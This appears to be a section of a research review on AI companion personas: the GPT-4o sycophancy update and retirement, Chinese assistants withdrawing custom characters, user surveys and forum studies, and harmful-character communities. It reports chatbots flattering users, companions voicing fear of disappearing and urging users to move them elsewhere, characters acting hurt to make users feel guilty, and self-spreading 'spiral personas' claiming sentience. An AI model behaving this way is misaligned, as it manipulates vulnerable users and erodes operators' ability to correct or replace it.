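OpenAI acted on the users' feedback and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had the control group that the Replika study lacked, but it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a sycophantic model can be expected to do well on all of them. Testing more users would have made the results more precise but no less misleading. To detect the problem, OpenAI would have needed to measure something that flattery doesn't improve, such as how often the model contradicted users who were wrong.

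OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This fast recovery depended on having the old model ready to run.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a launch over a model's behavior even if A/B test results were good. It also promised to announce subtle changes, which it had not done this time. By then it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. People who later campaigned to keep GPT-4o were attached to a persona that had already changed several times under the same name.

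### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. They began protesting within hours, and one told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

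After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it did not always get its replies. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, treats this routing as part of the same dispute. OpenAI meant it as a safeguard, but users attached to GPT-4o could lose the persona they knew when they were most upset.

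On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Free users could not choose it, so if the figure covers all users, it understates the model's popularity among those who could. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

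OpenAI pointed these people to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which it said their feedback had shaped, and to new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Anyone who chose GPT-5.1 had to switch again within four weeks, because OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on March 11, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. People could still rebuild their companion through the interface for developers, but only on an older GPT-4o than the one they remembered. Wu notes that OpenAI withdrew the later ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from that interface on February 17, so the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024.

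Two studies examined posts on the social network X with the hashtag #keep4o. Lai and a second coder read 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts, written between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. Some did both. Lai argues that removing users' choice turned private complaints into a campaign about users' rights. The evidence for this is an association between phrases in the posts, which is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it.

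Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted them. About 23,000 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes, and each could count toward two categories:

| Reason | Share of posts that gave one |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
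| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalized help and shared history | 11% |

Only 2% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. The accounts averaged ten posts each, so these figures reflect a committed campaign and are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

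Many campaigners called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, disputes this. It also says the companion literature supports seeing the protest as grief over the old model's replacement more than as a judgment of the new model's abilities. If so, users could still feel that someone had gone even if the new model matched the old one on every test of warmth.

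### China's withdrawal of custom characters

In summer 2026, three Chinese general assistants withdrew the characters that users had created. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compiles the terms of these withdrawals from the companies' notices and news reports.

| Service | Notice | End of custom characters | Access to old chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Date not established | June 30 | No longer displayed after closure |
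| Qwen (Alibaba) | Reported by July 4 | July 10, with wider agent services following on July 15 | Ended at shutdown |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | July 3 | July 15 | Users could view and save chats until October 15 |

The reports do not show whether Alibaba planned two stages or changed its schedule. All three companies suggested that users save their chats, for example by copying them or taking screenshots, and the notices for Qwen and Doubao also mentioned exporting text. This could be laborious. One Doubao user reported that there was no option to export conversations.

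The number of people affected is unknown. According to The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone*, Qwen had 167 million monthly users and Doubao more than twice as many, but neither company has said how many of them kept a companion. The headline of *‘I still miss him’* (Fu, 2026) refers to millions of bereft users, but the article gives no count.

The withdrawals coincided with China's new rules, but Yuan and colleagues caution that the timing does not show that the rules required them. In its notice, Doubao attributed its withdrawal to a "product adjustment". Dedicated companion apps such as Maoxiang and Xingye kept operating with added restrictions. Users argued about the reason for the withdrawals, with some blaming the regulators and others suspecting ByteDance of closing a free service to steer them toward a product that makes money.

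### Moving to Maoxiang

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, where they could create their characters again. The two apps' servers are not connected, and ByteDance provided no way to transfer a character's accumulated memory, though Sixth Tone describes the move as migration. The Next Web puts Maoxiang at roughly 3.9 million monthly users in June, down from a peak above 6 million. If 1% of Doubao's 382 million monthly users had moved there, Maoxiang's audience would have nearly doubled, so its later figures should roughly show how many did.

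Many who tried were unhappy with the result. 爱范儿 reports that the voice, way of reasoning and memory all differed, and that users complained the character's persona had collapsed. A woman who had used Doubao to develop stories told Sixth Tone that Maoxiang had advertisements and easily fell out of character, and she gave up. The user whose character was modelled on a former boyfriend moved her data to Maoxiang, then paid to recreate the character on another service, but neither version felt the same.

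Yuan and colleagues studied what users needed to recognize a companion after a move. They analyzed 89 discussion threads from Xiaohongshu, with about 3,400 comments and replies, written between April and August 2026. The new character had to bring up the shared past at the right moment, not just have it stored, and some characters referred to events that had never happened. Users also missed a familiar tone, or a companion that wrote to them first. One said the move felt like losing a lover a second time.

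Some transfers succeeded. One user found that the companion could still talk naturally about details from earlier conversations. Another rebuilt the character, the model and the memories one by one and felt that the companion had returned. Running a model on a home computer gives users the most control but takes equipment and skill. When someone in one thread recommended it, another user replied that they had no computer. Connecting a self-built interface to a company's model is easier, but that company can also withdraw the model.

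### Grief, approval and missing measurements

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years. She told Fu that she cried for days and never got to say goodbye. A postgraduate student, also named Li, had at one stage talked to a character from a video game for more than five hours a day. She told Sixth Tone that he had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt, and that she searched other platforms for traces of him after the shutdown. People who had lost characters shared export tools and helped each other sort their records.

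Some people on the social network Weibo, however, regarded the shutdown as a sensible step for efficiency and compliance, according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The reactions of parents, whose children the rules are partly meant to protect, are less well documented.

These accounts show that some people grieved, but not how many or for how long. Yuan and colleagues did not set out to measure well-being or estimate how common any reaction was. They had the least evidence for the period after the shutdown, because 14 of the 34 threads they had selected from it were no longer accessible when they collected the data. Surveying the same users in June and again in September would have provided a baseline. The companies could have done this, since they knew the date and could reach everyone affected.

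### How the cases compare

| Case | Notice | Reversed? | What remained | Where users went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | None | After seven weeks, for earlier users | The account and an altered companion | Not measured, but many posts mentioned refunds |
| Soulmate, 2023 | A few days | No | What users had copied | Other services, with recreated personas |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None | Within days | The service, with the earlier model back | No move needed |
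| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | Little or none | Within days, for paying users | The service, with a new model | GPT-5, or a paid plan |
| GPT-4o retirement, 2026 | 15 days | No | The service, with newer models | Newer models, or older versions for developers |
| Doubao, 2026 | 12 days | No | Three months of access to old chats | Maoxiang and other services |
| Qwen, 2026 | About 6 days | No | What users had saved | Other services |

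Luka and OpenAI reversed changes when they still had the old version and users wanted it back. In two of the three reversals, they restored it only for some users. Luka's cut-off date let existing users keep their relationships but prevented new users from forming the same kind. An operator could use such a rule to phase out a persona. The rule would be a poor choice for a persona that encourages self-harm, because the people most exposed to it would keep it longest.

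Longer notice did not reliably lead to calmer reactions. Posting about GPT-4o peaked around its retirement in February 2026, which OpenAI had announced two weeks ahead, rather than in August 2025, when OpenAI gave users almost no warning. However, people post to protest as well as to grieve, and two weeks is enough time to organize a campaign.

Some Replika and Doubao users felt that someone had disappeared, even though Replika's users kept their companions and Doubao's users could read their old chats for three months. According to 爱范儿, researchers at the MIT Media Lab call this "ambiguous loss", a situation in which the account and the records may still exist but the familiar partner does not come back.

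### Whether grief proves dependence

One reading is that the grief shows the regulators were right. Li Zhengxin, a communications professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that an AI companion can replace human relationships for highly dependent users, and that its constant agreement may leave them less able to accept disagreement from people. The woman with the character based on her former boyfriend seems to fit Li's description. According to the article, her chatting became an addiction and made her cling to the past.

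Grief alone is poor evidence of overreliance. A widow's grief does not show that her marriage was unhealthy, and someone can mourn a companion without the compulsion, exclusivity or loss of autonomy that would make their reliance excessive. Better evidence would come from before the loss, such as users having tried to stop and failed, or having given up seeing friends. The student who spent five hours a day with her character might have been overreliant, but her grief after the shutdown does not show that she was.

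The other explanation is that abrupt withdrawal did the harm. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which found over 80,000 posts about the end of AI relationships in five Reddit communities, argues that such endings are often essential, but become traumatic when a company cuts people off without helping them through the change or letting them end things on their own terms. The experiment on reverting to an old version gives this some support, since people expected to mourn less over the same cold companion when they could go back to the earlier one. But most of the expected mourning remained, and some Soulmate users were deeply distraught even though they had time to say goodbye. The way a companion is withdrawn probably explains part of the distress, and users' attachment to it probably explains much of the rest.

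The two readings are therefore easier to combine than their supporters suggest. If a user really is dependent, that is a reason to end the relationship more carefully, because dependent users have the most to lose from a sudden break. The readings do conflict over whether to withdraw a companion at all, and the answer depends on how people are doing a year later. By then, the grieving woman might be seeing other people, or she might be paying a third service to play the same man. The Replika posts cover less than a month after the change, and the Chinese threads cover less than four weeks after Doubao's shutdown. Both periods are too short to tell.

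*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that once many people are attached to a model, even changes made for safety become politically difficult or commercially costly, so operators should adjust a persona before attachment spreads. OpenAI's experience is consistent with this. It reversed the April update within days, but when it first tried to replace GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year, it backed down within about a week.

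An operator that has decided to withdraw a persona can still find out how best to do it. It could randomly divide users into groups and withdraw the persona from one group a month or two before the others, which would provide the control group that all the shutdowns lacked. Where a law sets the deadline, the operator could start early, or withdraw the persona from everyone on the same date but give only half of them a guided farewell and a complete export of their character. Surveys before the change and six months after it would then show whether this help made a difference, and whether people had turned to friends or to another chatbot.

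## Surveys, interviews and forum studies: how users and their communities respond

Users of companion chatbots also shape personas. They give the chatbot standing instructions, correct replies they dislike and keep records of the relationship, and some rebuild the companion elsewhere after an operator changes it. Researchers have studied this through interviews, surveys and forum posts. Unlike an operator's logs, these sources can cover several services at once and people's offline lives, but they include only people who choose to answer or post.

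### How people steer a companion

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied relationships with general assistants, mostly ChatGPT. The University of Toronto team interviewed 13 people, analyzed survey answers from 43, and collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 75,000 members. None of the 13 interviewees had set out to find a partner. They had started with tasks such as job applications or creative writing, so asking new users what they wanted a chatbot for would not have identified them.

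People differed in how much control they wanted. Some asked for traits such as humor in custom instructions, which the software adds to every prompt. Others felt uneasy about dictating a personality and preferred to discover one, so they let the companion choose its own name. They still influenced it, and one interviewee thought their companion had picked up its flirtatious manner from them.

To keep the companion stable, many users wrote "memory documents" recording milestones, past conversations and the companion's descriptions of itself. They stored these in ChatGPT or elsewhere, such as in Google Docs, and regularly removed outdated entries. One interviewee saved a statement the companion had written about its own nature, to remind it later if necessary. These documents resemble the persona reminders that researchers have tested in experiments. When an operator switches to a more cautious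 model, some users will therefore immediately give the new model a detailed account of how the old one behaved.

The chatbots also contributed to the attachment. Several people recalled their companion suddenly calling them "wife" or "husband", which they took as the start of the relationship. Some companions asked for memory documents, voiced fear of disappearing, or urged the user to move them to another service. Lee and colleagues think these apparent signs of self-preservation probably motivated people to act. The interviews don't show what users had written just before these messages, but an operator could easily search its model's replies for such pleas and train the model not to make them.

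After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some people described their companions as "censored" or "lobotomized", while others found the new model clearer and less sycophantic. Several had valued being "called out" by a companion because disagreement made it seem more authentic. Operators may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy without losing attached users, though a companion that disagrees with users could also strengthen their attachment.

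The mood of the Reddit posts had been improving slightly before GPT-5 and slowly worsened afterwards. Sampling may explain part of this. The researchers started from the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, so popular posts are overrepresented in the earlier months, and the later months probably contain more everyday complaints.

Restrictions and model changes rarely ended these relationships. Many people copied their documents to Claude, Grok, Gemini or another service, and Lee and colleagues question whether restricting companionship is the best safeguard. But they recruited in active companion communities, and someone who gave up a companion after an update would probably have left those communities. The team also kept only 43 of 502 survey responses after removing spam and low-quality answers. The study is good evidence of what determined users do, but it can't show how common such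 users are.

### What creators write into their characters

On Character.AI, how one user steers a character can affect millions of conversations. Kieserman and colleagues collected 5.76 million character descriptions from the site and classified those in two samples, one of popular characters and one chosen at random.

| What the description contains | Most popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
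| Clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Character from existing fiction | 39% | 57% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |

When the character and the user had unequal power, the character usually had more, for example as the user's boss or a celebrity the user worked for. Creators described obsessive characters as "jealous" and "overprotective". People on Reddit wrote that they also used characters to experience affection missing from their lives, to overcome writer's block, or to practice situations that had previously set off a mental health episode.

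A possessive character may therefore be behaving as its creator intended, in which case software that looks for persona drift would not flag it. The operator could find many such characters by reading their descriptions, but would then have to decide whether jealousy in a romance is harmful or just a convention of the genre.

Obsessive characters were twice as common in the popular sample, which suggests that users seek them out. But the researchers selected popular characters partly by message count, so a few people who chat for hours count for much more than many who try a character once. The platform's recommendations may also have helped some characters become popular.

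Creators do not fully control their characters either, and some say so in the character's greeting. When a character behaved badly, some Reddit users blamed the company, while others blamed the creator or the person chatting. Some complained that characters turned romantic or sexual without invitation, even in family role-play, but many more complained that the platform allowed too little. One filter setting for everyone cannot satisfy both groups. Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters intended for intimacy, and adding content warning tags like those on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own.

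### Companionship and well-being on Character.AI

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Of these, 237 also donated chats, containing 464,687 messages in total. The researchers measured companionship in three ways and compared each with a well-being score based on questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. A negative coefficient means companionship was associated with lower well-being.

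| Measure of companionship | How common it was | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Named it as their main use | 11.8% of respondents | −0.48 |
| Described their most-used chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of respondents | −0.32 |
| Share of donated chats that involved companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one such chat | −0.27 |

The first two rows show how much a question's wording matters. An operator that asked people to pick one main purpose would miss most of those who regard a character as a friend or partner.

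More intensive chatbot use in general went with higher well-being, but Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and lower well-being was stronger among intensive users. Their coefficients suggest that this is because well-being rose with intensity among people with other main uses (a slope of 0.30) but hardly varied with it among companionship users (0.30 − 0.31, or about zero). The intensity score also included questions about emotional connection to chatbots, so it measures enthusiasm as well as time. The researchers found no clear effect of this kind with their other two measures of companionship.

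Among people who named companionship as their main use of the chatbot, those who were more willing to confide in it had lower well-being (the slope for self-disclosure was 0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30). Confiding in a chatbot may make people feel worse, or unhappy people may have more to confide. In the donated chats, 18% of the conversations with highly personal disclosures involved suicidal thoughts.

The survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot establish what caused what. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship, which suggests that some of the unhappiness came before the chatbot use. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues also supports this interpretation, since it found no average effect of a warmer chatbot on emotional or social health. But its participants were new to their chatbot, while half of the survey's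 respondents had used Character.AI for over a year.

The survey included only current users, so it left out people who had quit because a character made them miserable and people who had made friends and lost interest. The sample came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. People who donated chats had to install a browser extension and could choose which ones to share. Zhang and colleagues adjusted statistically for who donated, but the adjustment could not recover chats that people withheld out of embarrassment.

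### Teenagers, unwanted romance and guilt

That survey excluded minors, whose experiences researchers have mostly had to infer from forums. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as likely to come from people aged 13 to 17.

Some posts described practical benefits. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person. Another practiced romantic conversations with a character and gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

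Others described losing control of the role they had set. One user created a parent figure, and the chatbot repeatedly made the relationship sexual. Another told the chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, but the sexual behavior continued. About a fifth of the posts fell under this theme of unwanted or stereotyped romantic and sexual behavior.

Some users edited the chatbot's messages to remove the advances. Where a service allows this, operators can learn from the edits without guessing anyone's age or state of mind. If many people delete romance from the same character's replies, that character is probably becoming romantic in a way they did not choose.

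The posts also described guilt towards the chatbot. One user knew the chatbot was not real but still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, because doing so seemed to hurt it. Another reported that a character acted upset whenever the user said they would be away. Stopping characters from acting hurt would address this guilt more directly than telling users that the chatbot is an AI.

Because of how the posts were selected, they cannot show how common any of this is. A keyword filter reduced 895,600 posts to 9,884 and gave extra weight to combinations such as attachment with distress or overuse with recovery, so a teenager who enjoyed fantasy role-play and wrote about the plot had little chance of being included. The model then estimated age from clues such as mentions of parents or exams. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct and it found 74% of the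 teenage posts, but the check did not verify anyone's real age.

### From Tay to the spiral personas

Users can also steer a chatbot together. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot aimed at 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter, where it soon began denying the Holocaust. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*).

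Today's companion models do not normally learn as they chat, so a group can no longer corrupt everyone's chatbot in a day just by talking to it. People can still share text that produces a particular persona, and they can influence later models through their ratings and through posts that developers collect as training data.

In September 2025, Adele Lopez described such a case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, after looking through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Lopez called the characters "spiral personas". According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, they claimed to be sentient and promoted quasi-religious ideas about "The Spiral" and recursion. Users posted on the personas' behalf, and some of the posts contained text that could start a similar persona in someone else's chat. One reader of Lopez's post, who described going through such an episode, reported that the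 same text recreated a persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi as well as ChatGPT. Models that reason before answering tended to return to their normal behavior.

Lopez had recorded 115 cases but guessed, in the discussion below *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, that the total was between about 2,000 and tens of thousands and was growing more slowly than before August 2025. Even the low end of that guess is about 17 times the count, which would miss people who keep such a persona to themselves. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, which may have contributed to the slowdown, but Lopez offered only an impression of the trend.

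Readers also disputed the comparison with parasites. One objected that Lopez had left out what the users believed and wanted, and argued that users who thought they were helping a fellow sentient being were misguided altruists rather than hosts. Lopez replied that the term applied only where a persona had done tangible harm, but could not honestly say that most cases were harmless. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the account had so far been fairly descriptive and raises the question of what the comparison predicts.

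In the logs of 19 delusional spirals described earlier, the chatbots claimed to be sentient in about a fifth of their messages. This confirms that long conversations can contain such claims, but not that the persona spreads from person to person. An operator could test for spread by checking whether people's chats changed after they pasted in text from a forum.

Ordinary monitoring would probably miss the pattern. If 20,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had such a persona, a random sample of 100,000 users would include two or three of them, and a tool like Clio, which discards small clusters, might drop them. Software that compares texts across accounts would be more likely to find the pattern, because the same unusual paragraph would appear in the chats of otherwise unconnected users. Staff could spot the match without reading the conversations, but they would need to read the paragraph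 itself to rule out other text that people share, such as recipes and homework prompts.

### What forums reward

Forums influence how people use chatbots even when nobody passes on a persona. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 chat screenshots posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They cite earlier research showing that shocking or failed exchanges become entertainment in these communities, which encourages people to test a chatbot's limits. A classifier limited to the chat text cannot distinguish someone abusing a companion in anger from someone doing it to amuse an audience.

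Companion forums also share many members with mental health forums. Of the connections Chu and colleagues found between companion forums and other communities, 40.8% were to mental health communities and 24.5% to communities about human relationships. Some users may therefore be getting support from people elsewhere, which an operator wouldn't see in their chats. The screenshots don't represent ordinary use well, because people post the moments they find striking and the typical excerpt has only five turns.

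The users in these studies also differ by gender. Chu and colleagues inferred that members of companion forums tended to be young men, 11 of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed were women, and respondents to the Character.AI survey were almost evenly split by gender. An operator that designed safeguards around any one of these samples could easily overlook users like those in the others.

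### Communities that build harmful characters

Some groups create characters that most operators forbid. *Character Flaws* (2025), by Graphika, a company that maps online networks, covers the platforms Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI as of the end of January 2025.

Graphika found over 10,000 characters that presented as sexualized minors or offered role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, and the other four platforms together had just over 100. Violent extremist and hateful characters were much rarer, with no more than 50 on any platform, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of characters.

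These counts come from a keyword search, which would miss characters that their creators did not label openly. The gap between Chub AI and the others may therefore partly reflect how freely people label characters there. The counts also don't show how many people use the characters.

Communities that promote eating disorders and self-harm existed long before companion chatbots, mainly on X and Tumblr, and adopted them early. Some members built companions that encouraged them to eat less. True-crime fans already devoted to real killers made characters based on them. Communities focused on sexual content formed around the technology, while individuals seemed to have made the extremist characters. Graphika found that skilled members in all these communities helped beginners.

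An operator can respond to an isolated extremist character by removing it. If the character comes from an eating disorder community, though, the members still have the skills and desire to build another, or they can move to a different platform. The same characters may also play different roles for different users. Some people join these communities to feel less alone, so a user who chats with such a character may need help more than a suspension. An operator would learn more from who created a character and which accounts share it than from a single conversation, but would have to track vulnerable people's social connections to do so.

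In the Reddit communities for adult content, Graphika saw a consensus that under-18s should not be on such platforms, and some members considered sexualized child characters unacceptable. When users worried that a character was sentient, others generally corrected them. The spiral communities, however, were spreading the belief that characters are sentient, so an operator cannot assume that a user community will make a problem either better or worse.

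### Where users go when a service becomes stricter

Users also find other chatbot services through online communities. After Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors, teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and developers of small services replied. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four developers.

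One developer, Dennis Colley, said he was trying to capitalize on people leaving Character.AI and that the core users of his service, HereHaven, were "16 to 25, give or take". Another developer, Minh Luong, got OpenCharacter's first 10,000 users largely by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and by his count it now has 100,000. Many of the platforms checked age only with a tick box. A third developer, Rudolf Fancsiki, said that stronger age verification would drive users away.

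Privacy was weak too. Noé Campo, who built Seewa AI in three weeks, advertised its conversations as encrypted and private, but he could read all of them and see the photos people uploaded. Luong had also read many of his users' chats, found some disturbing, and thought the users were rather young. When people had been away for several days, Campo's software emailed them messages based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you".

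The article shows that people are moving to other services, but not how many. Character.AI had more than 2 million minors' accounts. Even if every OpenCharacter user had come from one of them, that would be about 5% of the accounts, and Seewa AI had fewer than 400 users. But many of the 2 million accounts may have been inactive, and teenagers may have gone to larger uncensored services or general assistants. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism cites an analysis estimating that 110 companion sites received 46 to 91 million visits a month from the UK, but one person can make many visits.

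This kind of movement can make an operator's results look better than they are. Suppose a service has a million users, 1,000 of them overreliant, and a new restriction drives away 600 of the 1,000 and 50,000 of the others. The rate of overreliance among the remaining users falls from 0.1% to about 0.04%, even if nobody has become less dependent. The operator would then be wrong to conclude that the restriction had worked, even if its classifiers were perfectly accurate.

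Whether a restriction reduces harm overall depends on how many people move to another service and how much riskier that service is, and nobody has measured either. Suppose a share m of the people affected move to a service where the risk is k times as high, and the rest stop using companions and face no further risk. Total harm is then multiplied by m × k. If the new service is four times as risky, the restriction reduces harm only if fewer than 25% move. If 30% move, total harm rises by 20%.

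The most attached users are probably the most likely to move to another service, judging by the Toronto interviews and the protests over GPT-4o and Doubao. They are also the users restrictions are most meant to protect, so an average across all users would understate the problem. "You don't eliminate demand," Cristina López G, who co-authored *Character Flaws*, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. But inconvenience does reduce demand. Fancsiki expected users to leave over an age check, and some of them, particularly casual ones, might not look for a replacement.

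This uncertainty is a weak reason to leave a dangerous feature in place, since an operator is responsible for what its own chatbot does, but a stronger reason to follow people instead of accounts. The before-and-after surveys suggested for persona withdrawals would work here too, if they asked about every chatbot people use and included those who have left. Several operators could survey one shared group of users to show movement between the large services. Such a survey would include few users of tiny services like Seewa AI, so regulators would have to look for those services separately.
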